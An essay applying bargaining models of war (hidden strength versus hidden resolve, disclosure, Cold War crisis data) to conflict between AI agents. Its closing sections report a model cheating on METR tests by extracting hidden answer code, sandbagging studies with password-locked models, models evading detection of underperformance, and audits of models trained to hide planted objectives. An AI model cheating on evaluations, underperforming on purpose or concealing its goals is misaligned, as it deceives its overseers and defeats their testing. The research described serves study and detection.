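Making strength visible prevents every war in this example but doesn't reduce total losses, because B spends exactly as much on arms as the two sides would otherwise have lost from war and secret arming combined. The totals match because A's ultimatum leaves B with the same payoff in both cases. Under other ways of bargaining, either total could be larger, but the incentive to arm would remain.

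Dividing the prize according to each side's chance of winning can guarantee peace when only resolve is hidden, but it also gives both sides a reason to arm. If a visible build-up raises B's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.5, B's share of the prize also rises by 0.2, so B will spend up to that much on the build-up. A has the same incentive. If each spends 0.1 and their efforts cancel out, they divide the prize as before and have wasted 0.2 between them.

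### When the other side makes the offer

The arbitrator in the unravelling example rewards B for proving its strength, but an opponent who issues an ultimatum does not. A strong B facing an ultimatum is in the same position as the resolute B that had no reason to send a costly signal. If its cost of fighting is 0.2, it gets 0.3 whether it proves its strength and settles or goes to war. If disclosure makes it even slightly vulnerable, it would rather fight than disclose and settle.

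*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) examines this problem in general. In one application, a proposer suggests a policy and the other party can veto it and keep the status quo. If the vetoer discloses exactly what it wants, the proposer chooses a policy that the vetoer is only just willing to accept. The vetoer can therefore never strictly gain from full disclosure, so unravelling need not happen. Full disclosure, silence and many kinds of partial disclosure can all be equilibria.

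Partial disclosure can greatly reduce the chance of war. In the earlier example, with p = 0.6 and cA = 0.1 and cB anywhere from 0 to 0.4, A demanded 0.75 and the chance of war was 37.5%. Suppose, unrealistically, that B could prove its cost was below 0.15 without revealing the exact figure. Every type of B that can prove this does so. A's best demand from these types is 0.625, which five in six accept. A still demands 0.75 from the rest, and they all accept. The chance of war falls to about 6%, and both sides do better on average. If B could prove only its exact cost, it would gain nothing by doing so.

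Ali and colleagues' full result requires many possible types, none of them very likely, so it does not apply directly to examples with two types. They also consider a buyer and a seller, with chance deciding who names the price. Unravelling still does not occur, because what the buyer discloses about its own value matters only when the seller makes the offer. The same reasoning applies to B's resolve but not to its strength, because when B makes the demand, A will concede more to a B that has proved it is strong. Shared bargaining power therefore gives B a reason to show its strength but not its resolve.

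### Disclosure with conditions attached

Even if disclosure makes B vulnerable, B might agree to it on condition that A does not exploit what it learns. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) analyzes what parties could achieve if they could make and enforce such conditions without a trusted mediator.

One example is a version of Slantchev and Tarar's model in which B has a weak point in one of two places. A would gain from a surprise attack on the weak point but lose more by attacking the wrong place, so it does not guess. Inspectors sent to assess B's army would also discover where the weak point is.

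With the numbers above and a 30% chance that B is strong, A demands 0.9, and a strong B fights for a payoff of 0.3. If an attack on the weak point would reduce B's payoff by 0.1, a strong B that let the inspectors in would get only 0.2. It therefore keeps them out, and there is a war. B would let them in if A had first bound itself to leave the weak point alone and to accept a division based on B's true strength.

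In the model, each party acts through what DiGiovanni and Clifton call a device, which could be a computer program. A device can read the other side's device, prove its owner's type and bind its owner to an action. The agreement then works as follows:

1. Each party learns its own type and submits a device.
2. Each device checks whether the other is of the agreed kind.
3. If both are, they disclose their owners' types and carry out the outcome agreed for those types.
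4. If one is not, the other discloses nothing to it and carries out a punishment.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that an outcome can be an equilibrium of this game if it is feasible and gives every type at least what it could secure while being punished. This includes outcomes in which nobody ever fights. In Fey and Ramsay's analysis of hidden strength, peace could be impossible to guarantee because weak types would copy strong ones. The devices prevent this by proving each party's type before acting on it.

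Even so, A may not want a peaceful agreement. In the example, A averages 0.75 from its risky ultimatum but would get only 0.64 from a division that followed strength. That division can still be an equilibrium, because B can use its device to threaten to reject every offer, which would leave A with 0.54. An agreement that gave A 0.9 against a weak B and 0.6 against a strong one would be easier to accept. A would average 0.81, a strong B would get 0.4 instead of 0.3, and a weak B would lose nothing. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that parties may fail to settle on one of the many possible agreements.

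A device that accepts only exact copies of itself would reject one that behaves identically but has different code. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore design a program that checks what the other program would do, and discloses and cooperates if the other would as well. Two such programs could go on simulating each other forever. To prevent this, each cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, using a random signal that both can see. This lets a party gain a little by cheating, at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game if the probability is 1%.

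A party that lets others inspect its program could reveal its private information. One solution is to keep that information separate from the code that governs strategy. Another is for each AI agent to put a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other and report only what the agents' devices have agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and power to commit that their result requires.

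An earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), points to a simpler solution. If B could prove its strength without exposing its weak point, it would not need to attach conditions to disclosure, because ordinary unravelling would be enough to bring the information out. But A makes the offer in this example, so a strong B still has no positive reason to disclose unless A leaves it some of the benefit of peace.

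### When the secret is resolve

The same version includes an example in which the hidden fact is how much each side wants the prize. Two firms bid for a good, and both pay their bids whether they win or lose. Each firm's value for the good is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only that firm knows it. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its value, and each bids half the square of that value. A firm with a value of 0.8 bids 0.32 and wins four times in five, so its average payoff is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.32.

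Suppose instead that both firms can prove their values and have agreed that the one with the higher value will win with a tiny bid while the other bids nothing. The firm with a value of 0.8 can now expect to gain almost 0.64, twice as much as before. Without proof, the agreement would fail because each firm would exaggerate its value.

When strength is visible, the parties can keep the peace without proof of resolve by dividing the prize according to p. Proof matters if A insists on more than p. In the example with p = 0.6, suppose A binds itself to demand p plus half of the cost B proves. A then averages 0.7 instead of 0.656, B averages 0.3 instead of 0.278, and there is no war. The least resolute types of B would do worse than under the ultimatum, but they would still disclose their costs, because refusing would reveal their low resolve and lead A to demand even more.

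Resolve is harder to prove than strength. An inspector can count forces that already exist, but to prove its resolve, B has to show what it would choose in a war that has not happened, and that the motives it reveals are the ones that will determine its choice. A promise by A not to exploit this information doesn't make it easier to check. It is uncertain whether one AI agent could verify another's resolve.

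### Why capable agents might still not disclose

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni discuss this problem in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, one of a series of posts on conflict between artificial general intelligences (AGIs). They distinguish unconditional disclosure from disclosure that depends on a commitment by the other side. An agent might fail to disclose unconditionally either because it can't or because it has no incentive to. They argue that agents fail to disclose conditionally only when they can't, because an efficient equilibrium is always available to agents that can. This claim is too strong, because agents can fail to coordinate on an efficient equilibrium, as they recognise in the same post, and a party in A's position may prefer to gamble on an ultimatum.

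Disclosure might be infeasible even for very capable agents. If it takes a long time to build a successor that others can inspect, an agent that stops to do so may fall behind its rivals. AI systems may also become able to start destructive conflicts before they can examine each other's inner workings.

The third reason, which bears most directly on resolve, is that an agent's willingness to fight may depend on too many factors to summarise. The only way to discover it may be to run resource-intensive simulations of what the agent would do in different situations. Clifton and colleagues also warn that partial progress could make matters worse, because agents that can make more credible commitments may use them to issue more threats. Losses from conflict could therefore rise before they fall.

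## Evidence from crises, intelligence records and laboratory games

The models assume that resolve is harder to observe than strength, and they predict that hidden resolve will still cause wars when strength is visible. Both claims are hard to check because governments rarely publish how sure they are about an opponent. US records from the Cold War help with the first claim because they show what advisers told presidents in private during decisions about whether to use force.

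### How certain advisers sounded

The records cover 61 crises, from Eisenhower's presidency to Carter's, and contain 5,404 statements by 176 people, all from memos to the president or meetings he attended. A computer program trained on 475 passages that a researcher had labelled by hand sorted the advice into military and political content. Military content was about the size, quality and location of the opponent's forces. Political content was about its resolve, its unity at home, and the difficulty of turning victory in battle into the desired political result. The measure of uncertainty was the share of words that came from a list of 96, such as "possibility" and "unpredictable".

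Advisers sounded less certain about politics than about military matters, even when both kinds of advice came from the same department. Words of uncertainty made up 5.6% of what State Department officials said and 5.0% of what other advisers said, a relative difference of 12% (margin of error 11 percentage points). The gap was larger, at 38% (margin of error 27 points), between diplomats talking about politics and defence officials talking about military matters.

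Before the United States sent troops to the Dominican Republic in 1965, defence officials were sure that two divisions or fewer could stabilise the island. Thomas Mann of the State Department warned that "loyalties of the troops outside the capital are still uncertain." Seven years after American combat troops arrived in Vietnam, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff was still surprised that the North Vietnamese "seem to be able to take unlimited losses."

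Diplomats sounded only slightly less certain than other advisers on purely military subjects, so the pattern probably doesn't just reflect a more cautious way of speaking. A bigger problem is that political content covers more than resolve. The loyalty of Dominican troops, for instance, affected who would win as well as how long the fighting would last. The records therefore support the view that military facts are easier to see, but they do not separate the cost of fighting (cB) from the chance of winning (p).

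An adviser can also sound certain and be wrong. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, describes a long disagreement between realists, who argue that security officials assess uncertainty without systematic bias, and political psychologists, who often find them overconfident.

Schub, in *Are You Certain?*, examined whether certainty about an opponent's forces makes peace more likely. He measured certainty in more than 850 texts from 44 US crises during the Cold War. When the available information justified certainty, it was associated with peace, as the bargaining models predict, but unjustified certainty could make war more likely. According to Schub, unjustified certainty is most likely when leaders have no combat experience or when the officials who run diplomacy are absent from the discussion.

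The ultimatum example shows how false certainty can make war more likely. When p was 0.6 and A knew it, the chance of war was 37.5%. If A is wrongly sure that p is 0.8, it demands 0.95, and the chance of war rises to 87.5%. If A is wrongly sure that p is 0.4, it demands only 0.55 and there is no war. When the two errors are equally common, the average chance of war is about 44%. This is higher than 37.5% because overestimating p adds 50 percentage points to the chance of war, while underestimating it can remove at most the original 37.5.

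Before invading Iraq in 2003, the US government misjudged the country's politics more than its army. When coalition troops reached Basra, President Bush reportedly asked, "why aren't they cheering?" The State Department, which knew the most about Iraqi politics, had only a marginal role in the planning.

### How observers judge resolve

When resolve is hard to see, people have to infer it from other evidence. Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2019) studied these inferences with a conjoint experiment in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*. Participants in a conjoint experiment judge descriptions whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate each feature's effect separately.

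Ordinary citizens relied heavily on capabilities, stakes, costly signals and past actions to judge resolve. Visible strength therefore affects what people believe about resolve, even though strength and resolve are independent in most of the models.

This inference is partly correct. In the earlier example, where B loses 10 by fighting and values the prize at anywhere from 0 to 50, a B with a 40% chance of winning fights half the time, while a B with an 80% chance fights three quarters of the time. People are right to expect a strong state to stand firm, even though it may care no more about the prize than a weak one does.

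Visible strength can cause wars if people treat it as evidence of resolve and wrongly conclude that weak states care less. In the earlier ultimatum with two types of B, A should risk the large demand only if the chance that B is resolute is below 50%. Suppose that 60% of weak Bs are resolute, but A sees their weakness and estimates 40%. A then makes the large demand and goes to war 60% of the time. With the correct estimate, it would have made the safe demand.

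Participants also saw democracies as less resolved than autocracies. A group of elite decision makers shared this view and interpreted costly signals in much the same way as the public. This view fits poorly with some theories of audience costs, which predict that democracies will seem more resolved because voters can punish a leader who backs down. However, someone could think democracies generally irresolute and still believe a particular public commitment.

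The experiment measured people's beliefs about resolve but did not test whether those beliefs were correct. Observers of real events may disagree about what they show. When Chinese forces crossed the median line in the Taiwan Strait during exercises, many foreign observers concluded that China was ready to fight over the island, while others concluded that it was unwilling to carry out its threats.

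### Who ends up in a crisis

Leaders also use what they can see when they decide whether to start a dispute, which makes records of crises misleading. Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, examined this problem in three-party disputes. A challenger threatens a smaller state, the protégé, and a defender warns the challenger off. The challenger then backs down or acts, and if it acts, the defender decides whether to fight.

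In a constructed example, 100 states are considering such a challenge. Eighty are probing and would back down if the defender issued a serious warning, while the other 20 are determined and would go ahead anyway. If the defender has no visible tie to the protégé, all 100 make the challenge, and 80 back down when warned.

Now suppose the defender has a public alliance with the protégé. Most of the probing states and some of the determined ones expect resistance and don't issue a challenge. Two probing states and eight determined ones still do, so the warning works in only two crises out of ten. The alliance reduces the number of attacks from 20 to 8, but a researcher who studies only crises would see the warning's success rate fall from 80% to 20%.

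This is a selection effect, in which the cases available for study differ systematically from those that never arose. Fearon (2002) argues that the problem extends well beyond deterrence. It can occur whenever a historical case exists because of choices by people who also influence its outcome.

Visible military strength also leads challengers to avoid a defender's most important interests and test it on minor ones, where they doubt that it will respond. Many of these challengers are only probing, so a serious warning often works. Fearon therefore predicts that warnings will succeed more often when the defender is visibly strong and fail more often when it has a visible interest in the protégé.

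The older view also predicts that strength will go with success, but its explanation is that the weaker side backs down because it is weaker. Fearon objects that a challenger could usually see that it was weaker before it made the threat, so weakness alone cannot explain why it later backs down.

He tested his predictions on 58 crises since 1885 that Paul Huth and Bruce Russett had collected. In the table below, a warning worked if the challenger did not carry out its threat.

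| Crises compared | Warnings that worked |
|---|---|
| Minor power challenged a major power | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| All other pairs | 16 of 38 (42%) |
| After 1945, defender had nuclear weapons | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| After 1945, defender had no nuclear weapons | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| No earlier crisis between the two | 16 of 18 (89%) |
| Earlier crisis between the two | 18 of 40 (45%) |

(Two of these rows correct apparent slips in the article. It gives the number of other pairs as 34, but its test statistic and the size of the sample both fit 38. It also describes the 18 cases in the last row as failures, which does not fit its total of 24 failures.)

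The results for nuclear weapons are the best evidence for Fearon's explanation. A nuclear threat could have persuaded the challenger to back off in at most two of the 15 postwar crises with a nuclear defender. The issue at stake distinguished these 15 crises from the nine in which the defender had no nuclear weapons. Only one of the 15 nuclear defenders shared a border with its protégé, compared with five of the other nine defenders. Most of the challenges to nuclear defenders were probes in places that the defender might not have thought worth a fight, such as Iraq's threat to Kuwait in 1961, shortly after Kuwait became independent of Britain.

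The evidence about interests is weaker. Warnings were significantly less likely to work when the defender had an alliance with the protégé, and perhaps also when the two were close neighbours. Both ties made the defender more likely to fight if its warning failed, as the theory predicts. Trade did not fit the pattern, because defenders that traded heavily with the protégé were more likely to fight for it, yet their warnings did not fail more often. Challengers seem to have overlooked trade as a sign that the defender would fight. Fearon suspects that crude measures produced this result, but challengers may really have misperceived the defender's interests.

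A warning was less likely to work if the defender and challenger had been in an earlier crisis, however that crisis had ended. Fearon found no reliable difference between defenders that had bullied the challenger, given in to it or reached a stalemate. He argues that any crisis shows that both sides care about some issue more than most states would, so a challenger that comes back is likely to be determined.

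Visible strength predicted success fairly well in these crises, so selection does not hide its effect completely. But success means different things in different crises. A strong defender may face no challenge to its vital interests, and then win an easy dispute over a minor one. Sechser's powerful coercers also adjust to visible strength, by asking for more, and so they fail more often. In both cases, the rate of success depends on what the stronger side is trying to get or keep.

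### Satellites and surprise attack

If governments adjust to any visible advantage, a change in how much they can see may be easier to study than a change in their strength. *Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) therefore studies reconnaissance satellites, counting militarised disputes with many casualties between pairs of states from 1950 to 2010.

Two states were significantly less likely to have a serious dispute if either the potential attacker or its target had reconnaissance satellites, and the effect was especially strong when both had them. This is the most direct evidence that visibility reduces conflict.

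Which kind of visibility matters is less clear. Satellites can show how many tanks an opponent has, which helps a government estimate p. They can also show that the tanks are moving toward the border. Writing for the Lowy Institute, the two scholars emphasise the second use, arguing that satellites make surprise attacks harder and invasions less likely to succeed.

The bargaining model suggests that preventing surprise could keep the peace even if nobody learned anything new about the balance of strength. Suppose A has a 70% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 50% chance if B does. With the usual costs of 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B, A can get 0.6 by attacking first, so it will not accept less. B can get 0.3 by attacking first, so it will not concede more than 0.7. The advantage of surprise has narrowed the bargaining range from 0.3 to 0.1. If that advantage were a little larger, no settlement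 would be better for both sides than attacking first, even if each knew everything about the other.

Satellites would restore the full range by removing the advantage of surprise. They also helped the United States and the Soviet Union verify arms limits, which makes promises easier to rely on. Either effect could explain the results even if satellites did not reduce uncertainty about strength.

Countries with reconnaissance satellites also tend to be rich and well armed, and many have nuclear weapons or powerful allies, so the effect of the satellites is hard to isolate. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but are unlikely to remove it, because countries did not get satellites at random. The result also concerns only serious disputes. If satellites work like visible strength in the earlier example with four information conditions, disputes might become less destructive without becoming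 much rarer.

### Germany, Israel and Ukraine

Historical cases can show which facts leaders lacked, but not how often the same uncertainty ended peacefully. Fey and Ramsay use two cases to illustrate the difference between hidden resolve and hidden strength. In the 1930s, other governments knew fairly well what arms Germany had but were unsure what Hitler wanted and what he would risk to get it. In the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, the uncertainty was about how well Israel's army would fight.

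Britain learned about Hitler's aims mainly from what he did after each concession. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France agreed that Germany could take the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Six months later, German troops occupied Prague. Suppose a leader with unlimited aims always breaks such an agreement, and one with limited aims does so 30% of the time. An observer who had thought the two equally likely should then raise the chance of unlimited aims to about 77%, a change that a better count of German aircraft would not have justified.

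Powell's argument about 1939 suggests that hidden aims better explain why Britain negotiated for so long than why war broke out. Fearon's findings about earlier crises give little support to the lesson usually drawn from Munich, that such a concession destroys a state's credibility.

The 1973 war fits hidden strength better than hidden resolve. Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal on 6 October while Syria attacked the Golan Heights. Both made early gains, but within three weeks Israel had recovered and crossed the canal itself. No one could be sure how well each army would fight in such an attack until the first days of the war.

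In 1973, Israeli intelligence officers could see Egyptian and Syrian forces gathering, but they thought Egypt was not yet willing to start a war. They misjudged its resolve, while the Arab side was mainly uncertain about strength. The war is therefore a case of hidden strength only from the Arab side's perspective.

Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, anyone could see the Russian build-up in commercial satellite pictures. In an article for Good Authority, Early and Gartzke contrast this with 2014, when Russia took Ukraine by surprise by sending soldiers without insignia, known as "little green men". They argue that Russia could not invade a larger part of the country covertly.

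Russia's military build-up before its 2022 invasion of Ukraine was visible, but that did not prevent the war. Russian officials denied any plan to invade, while the US government warned publicly that an invasion was likely. The build-up showed that Russia could invade but not whether it would, because the same troops could have been used to attack or to extract concessions. Moving them was expensive, but a government that was only bluffing might also have paid for it.

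The case also shows that strength can be hard to judge even when capability is visible. Many outside experts expected Kyiv to fall quickly, and Russia evidently did too. Satellite pictures could not show how well Russian units would work together or how hard Ukrainians would fight, so observers could count the forces on each side and still be badly wrong about p. They also had to guess how much loss each side would tolerate.

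Gartzke and Early wrote during the war that satellites showed Ukrainian soldiers where Russia was preparing to strike, so they could ready their defences or attack first. If attackers expect this, invasion becomes less attractive. But a government that overestimates its army, or underestimates its opponent's resolve, may still think an attack worthwhile.

### Why individual wars are hard to predict

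Gartzke also argues more broadly that research on war can explain only so much. When governments bargain, they can take account of the causes of conflict they can see, so whether they fight depends on what they cannot see. Researchers usually cannot see it either, so it belongs to the error term, the part of the outcome that the measured factors do not explain.

In the ultimatum example, a researcher who knew p, the demand and the range of B's possible costs would do no better than A at predicting which disputes would end in war, because that depends on B's actual cost. If public records had revealed that cost, A could have read them and made a different demand.

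Early and Gartzke similarly explain why military technology seems to have so little effect on whether states fight. A better weapon makes its owner bolder and its opponent more cautious, so it may mainly change the terms of the settlement.

This argument applies mainly to predicting individual wars. Researchers can still measure conditions that change the risk on average, and satellites may be one of them. Historians who can read both sides' archives also know things that neither side knew at the time. The argument also assumes that leaders use the information they have, which overconfident leaders may not do.

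### What a laboratory game can separate

Selection and unobserved costs are easier to deal with in a laboratory. An experimenter can assign p and both costs, decide what each player sees, and make every pair bargain. The experimenter can therefore hide strength and resolve separately, which no historical record allows. The comparison needs four groups, with strength, resolve, both or neither hidden from A.

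The earlier examples provide predictions for such a game, and they show that a careless design could miss the effect of visible strength. When p was equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the chance of war was 39.0% with both strength and resolve hidden and 37.5% with only resolve hidden. By the usual standards, an experimenter would need about 17,000 bargains in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level.

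If p could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, the predicted chances would be 62.5% and about 37%, and about 60 bargains in each group would be enough to detect the difference. With the narrower range, an experiment of ordinary size would probably find no effect, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that seeing strength never matters. Recording how much the players lose from fighting could also reveal an effect that does not show up in the number of fights.

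Players also bring their own resolve to the experiment. In ultimatum experiments, people often refuse offers they consider unfair, even when refusing leaves them with nothing. A player with an assigned cost of 0.2 may therefore behave like one with a lower cost. Experimenters can measure this effect in the group where A sees both p and the assigned cost. The model predicts no fights there, so any that occur must come from mistakes or from motives the experimenter did not assign.

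## How well AI agents can read each other's capabilities and values

For two AI agents, whether strength is visible and resolve hidden depends on what each can find out about the other. As before, let k be what a fight would cost B and v what the prize is worth to B. The smallest share B would accept instead of fighting is

1 − p − k/v.

A needs p, k and v to find B's limit, and each depends on different evidence.

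| What A might examine | What it helps A estimate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| B's test scores | p | B's computing power, access and allies |
| B's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model responds) | p, and perhaps v | B's instructions and the number of copies running |
| B's backups and defences | k | How much B minds losing what it cannot replace |
| Audits for hidden objectives | What B wants | How much B would give up for it |
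| B's choices between settling and fighting | k/v | Whether B would choose the same way in a real dispute |

### From a test score to a chance of winning

One common measure of capability is the length of task a model can complete. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes how the testing organisation METR measures this. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon.

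In June 2026, METR (2026) reported three very different estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. The model cheated often, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
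| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust, even though OpenAI gave it two versions of the model and let it read the model's raw reasoning. A rival would rarely get that much access. Transformer notes that under the usual counting rule, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, so the choice of rule can also affect which model looks stronger.

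The usual rule makes sense for someone who wants honest work from a model, but it may understate how dangerous the model would be in a fight, where nobody enforces the rules and winning could depend largely on finding flaws in computer systems. The highest figure is probably misleading too, because METR judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models.

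Refusals create a similar problem, because a model's score then reflects what it is willing to do as well as what it can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 63.33% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, or 90.00% if refusals count as correct answers. The expert baseline was 80%, so whether Astra beats the experts depends on how its refusals are counted.

Even an exact score would not give p, because a test of coding skill does not show how scores translate into chances of winning. Suppose A has a time horizon of 16 hours and each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined horizons. Against Sol, A's chance would be 59%, 18% or 6%, depending on how METR counted cheating. If the chances instead followed the fourth roots of the horizons, so that a longer horizon mattered much less, the same three figures would be 52%, 41% and 33%.

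The right rule would also depend on the dispute. A less skilled model that runs 10,000 copies, or already has passwords to its opponent's network, might beat a more skilled one that has neither. Allies matter too, and skill at breaking into systems helps less against a well-defended opponent. A could estimate some of these things from the size of B's data centres or from public agreements, but could not learn them from B's test scores.

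### Doing badly on purpose

A model may also hide its ability by deliberately underperforming, which AI researchers call sandbagging. A state that hides its troops before a war feigns weakness in a similar way. Sandbagging is hard to detect because, as *Propensities Please* (2026) points out, testers have to compare the model's performance with its actual capability, which they may not know.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied the problem with a game at the UK AI Security Institute. A red team trained five models, two of which did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to find those two by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It judged only one of the five models correctly, missing one that was sandbagging and wrongly flagging the three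 that weren't. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right.

Training was much better at removing the underperformance than at identifying it. Training on a single correct example from the relevant test restored both sandbaggers to full performance. The same training also improved some honest models, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. This hardly matters to a rival estimating p, because it needs to know what B can do, whatever the reason for B's earlier score.

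Access to B's weights would therefore make B's capabilities much easier to read, because an agent with the weights can retrain B and an agent that can only exchange messages with it cannot. Taylor and colleagues warn, however, that full performance may be easier to restore in models that underperform until given a password than in models that underperform because of their own goals. The tasks they tested also had clear right answers, unlike most of the tasks an agent would face in a conflict.

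Current models can underperform when told to. When OpenAI instructed a model to do so on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform without detection, and the system card concludes that OpenAI probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance.

There is less evidence that models do this unprompted. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Claude Opus 5 found no instances, which is reassuring only if the monitoring would have caught them. Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra underperforms on safety tasks it doesn't like, but this is a suspicion.

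A high score that a model earns honestly is better evidence of its ability than a low one. If B solves a hard problem, A knows that B can solve it, but if B fails, it may have lacked the ability, held back or needed a better prompt. OpenAI therefore treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. If A knew everything else about the fight, it could use such results to set an upper bound on its own chance of winning, but not a lower bound.

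### Goldstein's argument that strength is hidden too

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a conflict between humans and AI systems with roughly human-level power. He argues that the two sides would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are so hard to measure.

Some of his reasons concern the AI systems. Scores on multiple-choice tests do not show how likely a system is to win, people know little about how a trained system will pursue its goals, and the system may use surprising strategies in a new environment. His other reasons concern the fight. The two sides might fight over information or parts of the internet instead of territory, and a weapon that works on people may not affect software. AI systems would also make decisions far faster than humans, and there is no past war of this kind to learn from.

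Differences in speed and physical makeup matter less when both parties are AI agents, especially if they are built on similar models. The lack of earlier wars would still be a problem.

Goldstein also considers the objection that if the outcome is equally hard for both sides to predict, they might still agree on the odds. He replies that humans and AI systems may analyse evidence differently, and that humans are likely to be overconfident. The first point is also weaker for two similar AI agents.

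The objection matters because agents can bargain without an accurate p. If both estimate p at 0.6 from the same evidence and the true figure is 0.5, they can still settle as if it were 0.6, since neither has a reason to think the other is wrong. Private knowledge is a greater danger than a shared error. For example, B may know that it failed a test deliberately, or that it has a second data centre. If A could retrain a copy of B, it could probably correct for the failed test, but it still wouldn't find out about the data centre.

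Goldstein is right that test scores are a poor guide to p. Strength may still be visible enough for the bargaining models to apply if each agent can examine the other's weights and count its computing resources. If the agents can see only published scores, it is safer to treat both strength and resolve as hidden.

### What a fight would cost an agent

For an AI agent, k might include lost computing power, deleted copies, or retraining that changes its goals. An agent with backups loses little when an opponent deletes one copy. B would like to prove it has backups, because a low k makes it look resolute, but showing A where they are might let A delete them too. A state faces the same problem when it shows inspectors its missiles.

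Part of k also depends on B's values. In the sandbagging test in *Propensities Please*, researchers tell a model that its goal is to help as many users as possible, and that a high score would lead to changes that stop it from pursuing that goal. Those changes would be a serious loss to the model if it really had that goal, and no loss otherwise.

Even an exact figure for k would leave B's resolve uncertain, because resolve also depends on v.

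### What an agent wants, and how much

The best evidence on reading values comes from models in which researchers have planted a hidden objective or habit. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or trying to make users emotionally attached. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right.

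The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used a second model to write many different pieces of text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format, raised this to 58.0%. Success across the tools averaged only 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received training that penalised confessions.

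Tools for looking inside the models raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models. On the models trained most strongly against confessing, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than without them. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports clearer results on a narrower task. Researchers planted three objectives in each of two models, including the promotion of a fictional dessert brand, and looked for internal features that a set of reference models could not account for. On average, these features were 5.2 to 21.8 times as active in the relevant answers as in the control answers. Suppressing them stopped the models from expressing the objectives. But the researchers already knew which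 prompts would bring out each objective, which a rival would have to discover.

Asking a model directly is unreliable even when it has nothing to hide. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about deliberate underperformance to ordinary models. One Llama model falsely confessed on three, and a smaller one on six. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) instead trains models to report their hidden objectives when questioned. It tests the training by giving a model a decoy objective that explains its suspicious actions without revealing the real one. Developers could train their own models this way, but a rival in a dispute has no reason to accept such training.

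None of these methods reveals a reservation value. An auditor who discovers that B favours Russia's interests still does not know what B would give up for them. To find out, A would have to see B choose. With p = 0.6, a fight is worth 0.4 − cB to B. If B would fight rather than accept a share of 0.20 but would accept 0.25, then cB is between 0.15 and 0.20. But if B knows that A is watching, it has a reason to refuse 0.25 as well.

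A less precise reading could still prevent wars. In the ultimatum with two types of B, A makes the large demand if the chance that B is resolute is below 50%. If 40% of Bs are resolute, A makes the large demand and the chance of war is 40%. If an audit identified 58% of resolute Bs and wrongly labelled 20% of irresolute ones as resolute, a positive result would raise A's estimate to about 66%, so A would make the safe demand. Only the resolute Bs that the audit missed would fight, and the chance of war would fall to about 17%. If the audit identified only 22% of resolute Bs, a positive result would raise A's estimate to just 42%, and A would still make the large demand.

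(The 58% and 22% are borrowed from *AuditBench*, which measured something else, and the 20% is an assumption.)

Sheshadri and colleagues study models that conceal what they want, but bargaining also gives an irresolute B a reason to exaggerate how much it cares. If irresolute Bs learned to pass for resolute in 40% of audits, a positive result would raise A's estimate that B is resolute to only 49%, and even the better audit would prevent no wars. Audits for bargaining would need to be hard to fool, both for agents that hide what they want and for agents that exaggerate how much they care.

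### Are machines easier to read than governments?

Someone with a copy of an AI agent can do something like rerunning a negotiation to see how the agent would respond to different terms, whereas historians cannot rerun July 1914 to see how Russia would have responded to different terms from Germany. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of its coding system, cut each conversation off before the last reply, and had Sol and Astra each continue from there. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. The replays were fairly realistic, since an AI judge comparing Astra's replays with the originals mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time.

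If A had a working copy of B, it could replay their negotiation thousands of times, varying the offers to find the point at which the copy began to fight. No intelligence service can do this with a foreign leader. The replays would let A measure k/v directly, without understanding B's internal activity or separating B's cost of fighting from the value it places on the prize.

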